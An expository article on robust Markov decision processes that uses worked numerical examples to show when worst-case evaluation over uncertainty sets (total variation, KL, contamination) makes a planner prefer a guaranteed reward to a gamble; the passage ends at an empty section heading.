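# Guaranteed rewards versus gambles in robust planning: when worst-case evaluation picks the safe option

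## What does it mean to plan for the worst case?

Robust planning is a family of methods for choosing actions when the planner does not know exactly how its environment behaves. A robust planner keeps a set of models that seem plausible, works out what each plan would earn on average under each model, and ranks the plans by their lowest average. Economists, operations researchers and people working on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards) have all used versions of this rule. The rule tends to favour fixed rewards.

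Suppose a planner has two actions. The sure option gives a reward of 40. The gamble gives either 100 or nothing, and the planner's best estimate of the chance of getting 100 is one half. A planner that treats this estimate as exact calculates an expected reward of 50 for the gamble, which is more than 40, so it gambles.

Now suppose the estimate is rough, and the data fit any chance of winning from 0.35 to 0.65. The gamble is then worth between 35 and 65 on average. A robust planner values it at 35, the worst case, so it takes the sure 40, even though the gamble is still worth 10 more by the planner's best estimate.

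### The model and the rule

The standard setting for problems like this is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of step-by-step choice. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) define an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each move between states, the probabilities of those moves, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of what happened earlier. The example is a very small MDP with one starting state, two actions, and an end state for each possible payment.

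A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. It may look back at the whole history so far, and it may randomise. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the usual way to score the stream is the discounted return, which adds the rewards up but shrinks the one at step $t$ by a factor $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ at least 0 and below 1. The expected return of policy $\pi$ under transition probabilities $P$ is then

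$$R(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. (With a single choice and a single payment, discounting changes nothing, so the example can ignore it.)

An ordinary planner plugs in its single best estimate of the probabilities, the nominal model, and looks for the policy with the highest expected return under it. A robust planner works with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which holds all the models it treats as plausible. The robust value of a policy is its expected return under the worst model in that set, and the planner's problem is

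$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; R(\pi, P)$$

or in words, maximise over policies the minimum over models of expected return. One simple way to build the set, which Grand-Clément gives as a first illustration, is to let every transition probability stray from its estimate by at most some $\epsilon$, with a smaller $\epsilon$ where there are more observations. The running example has $\epsilon = 0.15$. Only the chances are in doubt there; the planner knows that the payments are 40, 100 and 0.

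Much of the literature describes this formula as a game in which the planner commits to a policy, and then an adversary, often called "Nature", picks the model under which that policy performs worst. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same description for trained agents that must cope with disturbances after deployment. The adversary is a metaphor for the inner minimum, so using the formula doesn't require believing that the world is hostile.

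The worst model depends on the policy. A third action might be a bet that pays 100 exactly when the original gamble pays nothing. Its worst model is the one where the original gamble succeeds with chance 0.65, so its robust value is also 35. The planner therefore values the two opposite bets at 35 each, although one of them is certain to pay 100. No single belief about the chance of success could produce both values, so it would be wrong to describe the robust planner as simply believing that the chance is 0.35.

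### The worst model and the worst outcome

The robust planner looks for the worst model, but within each model it still averages over chance. The gamble's value of 35 is an average of many payoffs of 100 and even more payoffs of 0. "Worst case" could also mean a much harsher rule, where each action is valued by its worst possible outcome and the gamble is worth 0.

The harsher rule in reinforcement learning comes from Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*. Heger warned that expected value can be a "treacherous" criterion and gave a learning algorithm that minimises the worst total cost a policy could incur. García and Fernández (2015) present both rules in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The formulas differ only in that Heger's rule takes the minimum over possible courses of events, while the robust rule takes it over possible transition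 models.

They also reproduce an example of Heger's that shows the appeal of the harsher rule. One policy has an expected return of 311 and another has 310 (plus the same later reward in both cases). The first can return as little as 44, while the second never returns less than 310. A planner that maximises the average return chooses the first policy, risking a return of 44 for one extra point. Plenty of people would side with Heger and choose the second.

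The rule's weakness is that it ignores how likely each outcome is. In the running example, it would still take the sure option even if that option paid only 1 and the planner knew that the chance of the 100 was exactly 0.99. García and Fernández call the criterion too restrictive because it gives full weight to severe events that may be so rare that they never happen. Mihatsch and Neuneier came to the same conclusion in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Some experimental evidence also supports this criticism. García and Fernández report that when Gaskett tested Heger's algorithm in 2003 on a simulated walk near a cliff, with some randomness in the moves, it was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

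With the sure option at 40 throughout, the rules value the gamble as follows.

| Rule | Chance certainly 0.5 | Chance anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Average under the best estimate | 50 (gamble) | 50 (gamble) |
| Average under the worst model | 50 (gamble) | 35 (sure option) |
| Worst outcome | 0 (sure option) | 0 (sure option) |

Only the middle row changes from one column to the other. The robust planner has nothing against chance as such, and if it is certain of the 0.5 it gambles like anyone else. The two cautious rules do meet at an extreme: if the uncertainty set allowed every chance from 0 to 1, the worst model would be the one in which the gamble never pays, and its robust value would be 0 as well. (Both the plain average and the worst outcome belong to a larger family, the risk measures, which are rules for turning a random reward into one number.)

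### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists have names for the two columns of that table. Chance with known probabilities is risk. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is ambiguity. (The vocabulary is not very tidy: as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, the uncertainty set also goes by the name of ambiguity set.)

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the classic demonstration that people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. In the version that later authors usually retell, there are two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds black and red balls in an undisclosed mix. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour comes out. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, in either urn, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B.

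No probability for urn B is consistent with these choices. Someone who would rather bet on black from A than on black from B must think that black has a chance below one half in B. By the same reasoning, red's chance must also be below one half, but the two chances have to add up to one. Ellsberg still thought the behaviour was deliberate and orderly. In his account, people who choose this way act as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates indicate, though they do not expect the worst.

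Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, usually cited as 1989, when the journal version appeared) explained the pattern with a set of probabilities. The subject knows too little about urn B to settle on one prior (an initial assignment of probabilities), so considers several and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility among them. If the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 0.35 to 0.65, each bet on B is worth 35 and each bet on A is worth 50. Urn A corresponds to the sure option in the running example.

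The statistician Abraham Wald had already proposed the minimum rule for statistical decisions. In a passage that Gilboa and Schmeidler quote from his 1950 book, he recommends it for cases where a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". They added a proof of exactly which patterns of preference amount to following the rule.

Most of their conditions are routine (preferences are complete and transitive, for instance), but two matter most. The first, uncertainty aversion, requires that if someone is indifferent between two bets, a random mixture of the two is at least as good as either. To see why this might hold, suppose a fair coin decides between the two bets on urn B, worth 35 each, with heads backing black and tails backing red. Whichever ball is drawn, there is an even chance that the coin backed it, so the mixture involves risk but no ambiguity and is worth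 50 under every model in the set.

Classical expected utility theory rules this out. Under its independence axiom, mixing two bets with the same third bet never changes which of the two is better, so a mixture of two equally good bets is exactly as good as each of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with a weaker axiom, certainty-independence, which applies only when the third bet pays the same whatever happens. A constant payment cannot hedge anything, so the coin trick does not violate this axiom. They prove that preferences satisfy all of their axioms if and only if there is a utility function and a closed, convex set of probability distributions such that the person ranks every option by its minimum expected utility over the set. If the person is not indifferent between all options, the set is unique.

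The theorem describes a maxmin chooser's observable behavior, but economists disagree about whether anyone *ought* to choose this way. Klaus Nehring agrees with the critics Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the literature on ambiguity aversion has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational. Nehring proposes that a rational chooser aims at robustness, which is different from avoiding ambiguity, and that robust choice may legitimately break the usual rules of consistency between choices.

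### Why planners use it

Engineers came to the rule for a more practical reason. They usually estimate the probabilities in an MDP from finite data, so the estimates contain errors. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) start by observing that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, while estimates of those probabilities are often far from accurate. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002; journal version 2005) criticises the standard practice of ignoring these errors and optimising as though the estimates were true, which risks a serious loss in performance.

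Optimisation makes this problem worse, because a planner that compares thousands of policies and keeps the one with the highest estimated score is disproportionately likely to keep one whose score is inflated by a chance error. In the two-action example, the gamble might appear to be worth 50 only because the last few tries happened to go well.

Robust MDPs go back at least to Satia and Lave in 1973. According to Iyengar, the early work did not explain where the set of models should come from, and solving the robust problem took at least ten times the effort of solving the ordinary one. Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui addressed both problems by taking their sets from statistical confidence regions and showing that, for such sets, the robust problem takes only slightly more computation than the nominal one. This result requires that the worst case can be chosen separately for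 each state and action. Grand-Clément shows that for general uncertainty sets, even computing the robust value of one fixed policy can be intractable. Iyengar also drew openly on the economists, defining a policy's value as its minimum expected reward over a set of probability measures, which is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule applied to a sequence of decisions.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), an earlier paper with the same title as Grand-Clément's notes, uses a confidence region as the uncertainty set. It derives from the observed history a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, say 95%, and then finds the policy with the best worst case over that region. If the true model lies in the region, the policy's true expected return is at least its minimum over the region, which is the robust value. The planner can therefore promise that value with at least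 95% confidence.

In the running example, a planner who had seen 43 past plays of the gamble, about half of them successful, would get a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.65 for the probability of success. The planner could then be about 95% confident that the gamble is worth at least 35 on average, but not that confident that it is worth 50.

The promise is only a lower bound, though, and the true value may be well above it. If the real chance is 0.5, the planner that takes the 40 gets 10 less on average than it would by gambling, but if the real chance is 0.35, it gets 5 more. How often it misses out on the better gamble depends a good deal on how wide a set it starts with. After 400 plays with the same success rate, the interval shrinks to about 0.45 to 0.55 and the gamble's robust value rises to 45, so the planner gambles even though its best estimate hasn't changed.

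## When does worst-case evaluation switch a single choice to the sure reward?

Suppose the sure option pays $c$. The gamble pays $H$ with chance $p$ and a lower amount $L$ otherwise, so its average payoff is $L + p(H-L)$. The planner's best estimate of $p$ is $p_{\text{nominal}}$, and the lowest value in its uncertainty set is $p_{\text{low}}$. Lowering $p$ reduces the gamble's average payoff, so the worst model has $p = p_{\text{low}}$.

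An ordinary planner compares $c$ with the gamble's average at $p_{\text{nominal}}$, while a robust planner compares it with the average at $p_{\text{low}}$. Worst-case evaluation therefore changes the choice exactly when

$$L + p_{\text{low}}(H-L) \;<\; c \;<\; L + p_{\text{nominal}}(H-L).$$

If the right-hand inequality fails, the sure option is at least as good even on the best estimate, and there is nothing to switch. If the left-hand one fails, the gamble is good enough in every model the planner considers. Subtracting $L$ and dividing by $H-L$ turns the condition into one about chances:

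$$p_{\text{low}} \;<\; \frac{c-L}{H-L} \;<\; p_{\text{nominal}}.$$

The fraction in the middle is the gamble's break-even chance. In the running example it is 40/100, or 0.4, which lies between 0.35 and 0.5, so the robust planner takes the 40. The top of the uncertainty set doesn't affect this choice. If the set extended up to 0.99, with the same best estimate and lower end, the planner would still take the 40.

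The switch is also all-or-nothing. Tossing a coin to choose between the two bets on Ellsberg's urn B helps, but it doesn't help here because a fixed payment can't hedge the gamble. Any mixture of the two actions has a robust value between 35 and 40, so the planner does best by always taking the 40.

### Why wide gambles suffer more

Write $d$ for the allowed error, $p_{\text{nominal}} - p_{\text{low}}$. The gamble's robust value is then its nominal value minus a penalty of $d(H-L)$, the allowed error times the spread between the two payments. In the running example the penalty is 0.15 × 100 = 15, which takes the gamble from 50 down to 35. The switch comes when the penalty uses up the gamble's lead over the sure option:

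$$d^* = \frac{\text{nominal value of the gamble} - c}{H-L} = \frac{50-40}{100} = 0.10.$$

Two gambles with the same average can therefore have very different switch points. A gamble that pays 70 or 30 with even chances also averages 50, but its spread is 40. An error of 0.15 lowers its worst-case average by 6, to 44, so the planner still gambles, and it would do so until the error reached 0.25, where the average falls to the sure 40. A gamble that pays 1,000 with an estimated chance of 0.05 averages 50 too, but an error of 0.01 lowers its worst-case average to 40.

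The same rule holds inside larger problems. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* that planning with certain uncertainty sets is equivalent to ordinary planning with a penalty subtracted from each action's reward. These sets allow a separate error for each state and action. If the error is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, the penalty is the discount factor times the allowed error times half the gap in value between the best and worst next states. Lowering the chance of winning by 0.15 also raises the chance of losing by 0.15, so the total change is 0.30. Half the gap is 50, so without discounting the penalty is again 15.

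In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) study one-off decisions and plot each one's worst-case result against the size of the uncertainty set. On such a plot, the sure reward is a flat line at 40. The gamble starts at 50 and falls by 1 for every 0.01 of allowed error, so the lines cross at 0.10. Gotoh and colleagues call the slope at the start the worst-case sensitivity and show that, under mild conditions, it measures spread. It is zero only for a constant reward, stays the same if every reward rises by the same amount, and doubles if every reward doubles.

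### Total variation and Kullback–Leibler sets

When a gamble has two outcomes, an interval of probabilities fully describes the uncertainty. With more than two, the planner needs a measure of how far a probability model lies from its estimate, called the nominal model. The uncertainty set is then a ball containing every model within some radius of the nominal one, and the switch point is the radius at which the planner switches to the sure reward.

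*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, defines the total variation distance between two models as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. For a gamble with two outcomes, this is the difference between the chances of winning under the two models. The interval from 0.35 to 0.65 is therefore a total variation ball of radius 0.15, provided the ball holds only models with the gamble's own outcomes, 100 and 0. The choice switches to the sure reward at a radius of 0.10.

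The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL for short, compares probabilities by their ratio. For an alternative model $q$ and a nominal model $p$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $i$ runs over the outcomes. It is zero when the models agree and grows as $q$ moves away from $p$. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. To find the switch point, take the model in which the chance of winning is exactly the break-even 0.4 and work out its divergence from the estimate:

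$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} \approx -0.0893 + 0.1094 = 0.0201.$$

A planner with a KL ball therefore switches at a radius of about 0.020 nats. The running example's interval corresponds to a radius of about 0.046, well past that point. (The smaller numbers don't mean that KL planners are touchier. A total variation radius of 0.10 and a KL radius of 0.0201 pick out the same range of chances for this gamble, just as a distance can be a small number of miles or a larger number of kilometres.)

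When there are many outcomes, nobody wants to search through all the models in the ball. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use a standard formula that needs only the nominal model. If $V$ is the reward and $\delta$ is the radius, the worst-case average is

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\left\{-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-V/\lambda}\right] - \lambda\delta\right\}.$$

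The worst model behind the formula comes from multiplying each outcome's nominal probability by $e^{-V/\lambda}$, which shrinks good outcomes relative to bad ones, and then rescaling so the probabilities sum to one. A smaller $\lambda$ tilts the model more. At the switch point, $\lambda$ is about 247, which cuts the weight on the 100 by a third relative to the weight on the 0 and gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The formula's two terms are then about 45 and 5, and their difference is 40, as it should be.

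The same paper proves that robust planning becomes planning for the worst possible course of events once the radius of the KL ball reaches $\ln(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in the nominal model. For the gamble, this threshold is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. At or above that radius, the gamble is worth 0, and the planner behaves like one that follows Heger's worst-outcome rule.

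The choice between the two distances matters most for lopsided gambles. Gotoh and colleagues show that, for small sets, a total variation ball penalises a gamble by its range (its highest payment minus its lowest), while a KL ball penalises it by its standard deviation. Suppose a gamble pays 100 with chance 0.99 and otherwise nothing, and the sure reward is 89. The gamble's lead is 10 and its range is 100, the same as for the even gamble in the running example, so a total variation planner switches at 0.10 in both cases. But its standard deviation is only about 10, compared with 50 for the even gamble, so a KL planner switches only when the radius reaches about 0.169 nats, more than eight times the radius for the even gamble.

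KL seems the more sensible of the two when the error comes from limited data. With the same number of trials, an estimate near 0.99 is about five times as precise as one near 0.5, so allowing both the same error would be odd. This argument is much weaker if the concern is that the world may have changed since the planner collected its data.

### When a guaranteed reward stops being guaranteed

So far the sure option has been worth 40 in every model. That depends on how the set treats outcomes that have probability zero in the nominal model.

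A KL ball of any finite radius excludes every model $q$ that gives weight to an outcome with zero probability under the nominal model $p$, because the ratio in the formula, and so the divergence, is infinite. The recipe for the worst model also keeps such outcomes at zero, since it multiplies their nominal probabilities. The sure option leads to 40 with probability one under the nominal model, so it is worth 40 in every model in the ball.

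Total variation measures differences in probability, so raising an outcome's probability from zero to 0.1 counts as a change of just 0.1. Unless the planner adds a rule against it, the ball contains models in which the sure option sometimes leads to a different state. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) deliberately allows such models. In its main example, a good state pays 1 at each step and a bad state pays nothing. The agent never leaves the good state under the nominal model, but under the worst model within radius $\rho$, it moves from the good state to the bad one with probability $\rho$.

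Suppose, then, that the worst model can send the sure option to a state worth 0. A ball of radius $d$ lets it move a share $d$ of the probability there, so the sure option is worth $40(1-d)$. The gamble is worth $100(0.5-d)$, the same as before. They are equal when

$$40 - 40d = 50 - 100d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

The switch point has moved from 0.10 to about 0.167, and the running example's radius of 0.15 lies between the two. The estimates, payments and radius haven't changed, but the sure option is now worth 34 and the gamble 35, so the robust planner gambles.

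Allowing models that put weight on outcomes outside the nominal model doesn't lower the gamble's worst-case value, because the gamble can already end in the worst state. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) proves the general version of this. If a model in the ball puts weight on outcomes that are impossible under the nominal model, moving that weight to the worst outcome that is possible under it takes the model no further from the nominal one and doesn't raise the average. The worst case can therefore be found using only outcomes that are possible under the nominal model.

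The value of the worst state in the environment does not affect the comparison between the two options. Suppose that state is worth $m$, which may be a large negative number. The sure option loses $d(40-m)$ and the gamble loses $d(100-m)$, because the worst model takes probability away from the gamble's best outcome first. The gamble always loses $60d$ more, whatever $m$ is. For radii up to $p_{\text{nominal}}$, the switch point is the gamble's nominal lead divided by $H-c$, whereas the divisor for the restricted set is $H-L$. Both values can still fall a long way, which matters if a planner uses robust values for anything besides ranking actions.

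In a contamination set, a model from the statistician Peter Huber, the nominal probabilities hold with chance $1-\varepsilon$, and anything may happen with chance $\varepsilon$. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, give the worst case as $1-\varepsilon$ times the ordinary average plus $\varepsilon$ times the worst possible result. If that result is 0 for both actions, the sure option is worth $40(1-\varepsilon)$ and the gamble $50(1-\varepsilon)$. The gamble is worth more for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, so the planner never switches. If the contamination can only produce each action's own outcomes, the sure option stays at 40 and the planner switches at $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

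The order of the arguments in the KL formula also matters. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes a "likelihood" set, which swaps the two models and limits $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ instead. For data with finitely many possible values, this set contains every model under which the observed data is likely enough. Such a model can give some probability to an outcome that was never observed, so the sure option's worst-case value falls a little here too.

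The table compares the sets, each just large enough to lower the gamble's robust value to 35. Where a set allows any state, the worst state is worth 0.

| Uncertainty set | Sure option is worth | Choice | Radius at the switch point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, own outcomes only | 40 | sure option | 0.10 |
| KL | 40 | sure option | 0.0201 nats |
| KL with the models swapped | 38.2 | sure option | 0.0247 nats |
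| Total variation, any state | 34 | gamble | 0.167 |
| Contamination, any state | 28 | gamble | never switches |

Most of the literature favors the restricted sets, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, and with good reason. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a robot in a grid that can only move one square at a time. They argue that it makes no sense for the uncertainty set to include models in which the robot jumps across the room. Chen and colleagues point out that if losses have no upper limit, the worst possible result is infinite and the robust value is no use to the planner. They propose learning from data a region that holds most of the probability, allowing contamination only inside it, and bounding what lies outside separately.

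Unrestricted sets also make learning harder. In the example with the good and bad states, the agent starts in the good state and never leaves it during training, so it can't learn which action is better for getting back from the bad one. The paper proves that on at least one of two nearly identical versions of this problem, any learning algorithm falls short of the best robust policy by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of training episodes. It avoids this problem by assuming that the worst state has a robust value of exactly zero, for instance because the environment contains a failure state that gives no reward and has no exit. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) makes a similar assumption, which is needed only for total variation. The algorithms in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) avoid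 the issue by requiring that every model in the set has the same possible outcomes, which the paper calls constant support.

Still, the unrestricted sets address a real worry, that an agent may end up working in conditions its training never included. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe the choice as how much power to give the adversary. Too little leaves the agent unprepared for changes that really happen, while too much makes it overly cautious because it prepares for unrealistic ones. In a choice like the running example, however, a more powerful adversary can make the planner *more* willing to gamble, because the sure reward is no longer guaranteed. Whether a restricted set should keep the 40 guaranteed depends on where the certainty comes from. A rule that fixes the payment is a better reason to treat it as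 certain than an unbroken run of past payments.

### When the rewards are uncertain

Sometimes the planner knows the chances but is unsure of the payments. Suppose the chance of winning is known to be one half, but the prize could be as low as $100-e$. The gamble's worst-case value is $0.5(100-e)$, which falls below the sure reward of 40 once $e$ exceeds 20. The penalty is the error in the prize times the chance of winning it, and it doesn't depend on the gamble's spread. If the planner instead has an error bound for the action's average reward, Kumar and colleagues subtract that bound directly, so the choice switches to the sure reward once the bound exceeds 10.

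Uncertain rewards are generally easier to handle than uncertain probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* explains that a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights depend only on how often the policy collects each reward. If the probabilities are known, the weights are fixed, and finding the worst case means minimising a linear function. This holds over any number of steps, and the uncertainty set doesn't have to be rectangular. The return of a single gamble is also linear in the chance of winning, but over several steps the probabilities multiply, and the return is no longer linear in them.

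Doubts about the chance of winning and the size of the prize can together switch the choice to the sure reward, even when neither would alone. Suppose the sure reward is 40 and the gamble offers a 0.5 chance of winning 100. If only the chance is in doubt and might be as low as 0.45, the gamble's worst-case value is 45. If only the prize is in doubt and might be as low as 88, the worst-case value is 44. The planner gambles in either case. If both are in doubt, the worst-case value is 0.45 × 88 = 39.6, so the planner takes the 40.

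### The price of the switch

With the own-outcomes set, the sure option yields 10 less than the gamble on the nominal model and 5 more on the worst one, so it isn't obviously better. Someone who thought that one of these two models must be true would have to give the worst one a probability of more than two thirds for the sure option to have the higher expected reward. The maxmin rule doesn't use probabilities, so this threshold doesn't affect its choice.

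The tradeoff is least favorable right at the switch point. As soon as the planner switches, it gives up 10 in reward on its best estimate, and this loss stays at 10 however large the set becomes. The improvement in its worst case starts at zero and grows with the allowed error. A planner whose allowed error goes from 0.099 to 0.101 gives up 10 on its best estimate to improve its worst case by 0.1. The improvement equals the loss at an error of 0.20 and reaches 40 when the gamble might never win.

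Gotoh and colleagues argue that a large loss in nominal average, like this one, is a reason to look for better options. In their inventory example, contracts for returning stock reduce sensitivity to model errors and improve the trade-off. Suppose the planner here could buy a contract that takes 30 from the high payment and adds 30 to the low one, turning the gamble into the 70-or-30 version. If the contract cost 4, the gamble would average 46 under the nominal model and 40 under the worst. The planner would match the sure option's worst-case average while giving up 4 of the nominal average instead of 10.

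## What happens when the gamble takes several steps?

Many gambles pay off only after a series of steps, each with its own uncertain chance of failure. Suppose a project has five stages and pays 100 if they all succeed. If any stage fails, the project ends and pays nothing. The planner's best estimate is that each stage succeeds with chance 0.95, but the data would also fit a chance as low as 0.90. Instead of starting the project, the planner can take a sure 65. (The example leaves out discounting.)

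Under the nominal model, the project succeeds with chance $0.95^5$, or about 0.774, so it is worth 77.4, more than the sure payment of 65. If every stage is as bad as the data allow, the chance falls to $0.90^5$, or about 0.590. The project is then worth only 59.0, and the robust planner takes the sure payment. But if only one stage can be that bad, the chance of success is at least $0.90 \times 0.95^4$, or about 0.733. The project is then worth at least 73.3, and the robust planner starts it.

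As in a single choice, the planner has to decide how wrong each estimate can be, but when the gamble takes several steps, it also has to decide how many estimates can be wrong at once.

### The robust Bellman equation

In longer problems there are far too many policies to check one by one. Ordinary planners get around this with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the highest average, over the available actions, of the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The robust version takes the worst average in the uncertainty set:

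$$v(s) = \max_{a} \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \; \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ is the set of all plausible probability distributions over the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. This form of the equation applies when Nature chooses a distribution separately for each state and action, as in the work of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui. Uncertainty sets with this property are called sa-rectangular.

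For the five-stage project, the planner can solve the equation by working backwards from the prize.

| Stages left | Value with chance 0.95 | Value with chance 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 90 |
| 2 | 90.3 | 81 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 72.9 |
| 4 | 81.5 | 65.6 |
| 5 | 77.4 | 59.0 |

With one stage left, the worst-case chance of success is 0.90 and success brings 100, so the state is worth 90. With two left, success leads to a state worth 90, so the value is 0.90 × 90 = 81. Repeating this calculation back to the start of the five-stage project gives 59.0, so the robust planner takes the guaranteed 65 instead. It would have chosen a four-stage project, which is worth 65.6. The ordinary planner would accept up to eight stages, since $0.95^8$ is about 0.663.

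Many problems have no last stage to start from, because the agent can return to states it has already visited. Robust value iteration handles these by starting with any guess at the values and improving it in repeated sweeps. Each sweep puts the current values into the right-hand side of the equation for every state to compute new ones. If the planner starts by guessing zero for every unfinished state of the project, the first sweep gives the correct value, 90, to the state with one stage left. The second sweep gives 81 to the state before it. The fifth gives 59.0 to the starting state, and further sweeps change nothing.

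When the problem does loop, the values approach the solution but may never reach it. Grand-Clément's notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, the same guarantee as for ordinary value iteration. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, 90 sweeps remove about 99% of the initial error.

### How the caution builds up

Each stage of the project multiplies the robust value by 0.90 and the nominal value by 0.95. The ratio between the two therefore shrinks by a factor of about 0.947 per stage, as if the robust planner had an extra discount factor. After five stages the robust value is 76% of the nominal one, after ten it is 58%, and after twenty it is 34%. (Only stages that can go wrong in some model count towards this, so a long route whose steps all look certain loses nothing.)

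A one-step gamble with the same nominal value of 77.4 would lose much less. An allowed error of 0.05 would lower its value to 72.4, still well above the sure payment of 65. The planner would switch to the sure payment only once the error passed about 0.124, compared with about 0.033 per stage in the five-stage project.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) object in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* that this kind of planning assumes every parameter takes its worst value at once, which rarely happens. Whether the objection applies to the project depends on where the errors come from.

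Suppose the planner has tried each stage separately about 73 times, which puts the lower end of a 95% interval around 0.95 at roughly 0.90. Some of its five estimates will probably be too high and others too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a 95% interval for the whole project's chance of success goes down only to about 0.68. Even at that lower end, the project looks better than the sure 65. When errors are independent, their combined effect grows roughly with the square root of the number of stages, while the robust planner's penalty at first grows in proportion to the number of stages.

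If one contractor carries out all five stages and the planner has a single estimate of the contractor's reliability, an estimate that is too high for one stage is too high for all of them. The worst case is then 0.90 at every stage, so 59.0 isn't too cautious. Linking the stages therefore doesn't always make the robust planner bolder.

### Why planners use these sets anyway

Links between stages matter when a model that is bad for one stage is good for another. Suppose a two-day job pays 100 if the first day is dry and the second is wet. The days are independent, and each is dry with the same unknown chance $p$, between 0.35 and 0.65. The job succeeds with chance $p(1-p)$, which is lowest at either end of the range, so its expected payoff is at least 22.75.

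Working backwards gives a different answer. The lowest chance of a wet second day is 0.35, and so is the lowest chance of a dry first day, so the equation gives the job a value of 12.25. But the low chance of a wet day requires $p$ to be 0.65 and the low chance of a dry day requires $p$ to be 0.35, so the equation has combined two models into one that isn't in the set.

A rectangular set avoids this problem because it contains every combination of its local choices. The worst choices at each state therefore form a model that the planner considers plausible, and the step-by-step minimum equals the overall one. The planner could make the set for the two-day job rectangular by adding the missing combinations. Working backwards would then give the correct worst-case value, but that value would be only 12.25 because the larger set makes the evaluation more cautious.

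Without rectangularity, no efficient method works in general. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) explain in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* that even finding the worst model for one fixed policy is NP-hard for general sets. A fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, a class that includes many difficult scheduling and routing problems. The best policy may also need to randomise and remember the whole history.

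Grand-Clément's notes give a proof adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. It starts with any network of one-way links and treats each junction as a state. The agent makes no choices and earns 1 whenever it is at its home junction. The uncertainty set contains every assignment of probabilities to the links in which the probabilities into each junction add up to one and the probabilities out of it also add up to one. The worst case is the assignment that keeps the agent away from home for as long as possible.

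In a network of $n$ junctions, the average time between visits home can't exceed $n$ steps. The worst case for the agent is to take exactly $n$ steps every time, which lowers its value to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. That can happen only if the network has a tour that visits every junction once before returning home. Computing the robust value would therefore determine whether such a tour exists, which is an NP-hard problem. The condition on the probabilities into each junction makes the set non-rectangular because it restricts several states at once.

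Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets are the only kinds that let a planner find worst-case values by solving an equation like the one above, whatever the rewards are. With s-rectangular sets, Nature still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other.

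Some other sets do work if the reward never depends on the next state. The best known are factor sets, which Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) proposed in *Robust Markov Decision Process* for problems where a few underlying causes drive the probabilities in many states. Each action's probabilities are a fixed mixture of several shared distributions, and Nature chooses each distribution separately. In their experiments, the resulting policies outperformed policies from an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and on the nominal model.

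In the later paper, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang show that every such factor set has a corresponding rectangular set that gives each policy the same worst-case value. This makes the idea less appealing, because the improvement in the experiments must have come from comparing a factor set with an s-rectangular set that was larger than necessary. A planner who wants to use links between states to plan less cautiously has to give up something else.

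### Limiting how much can go wrong

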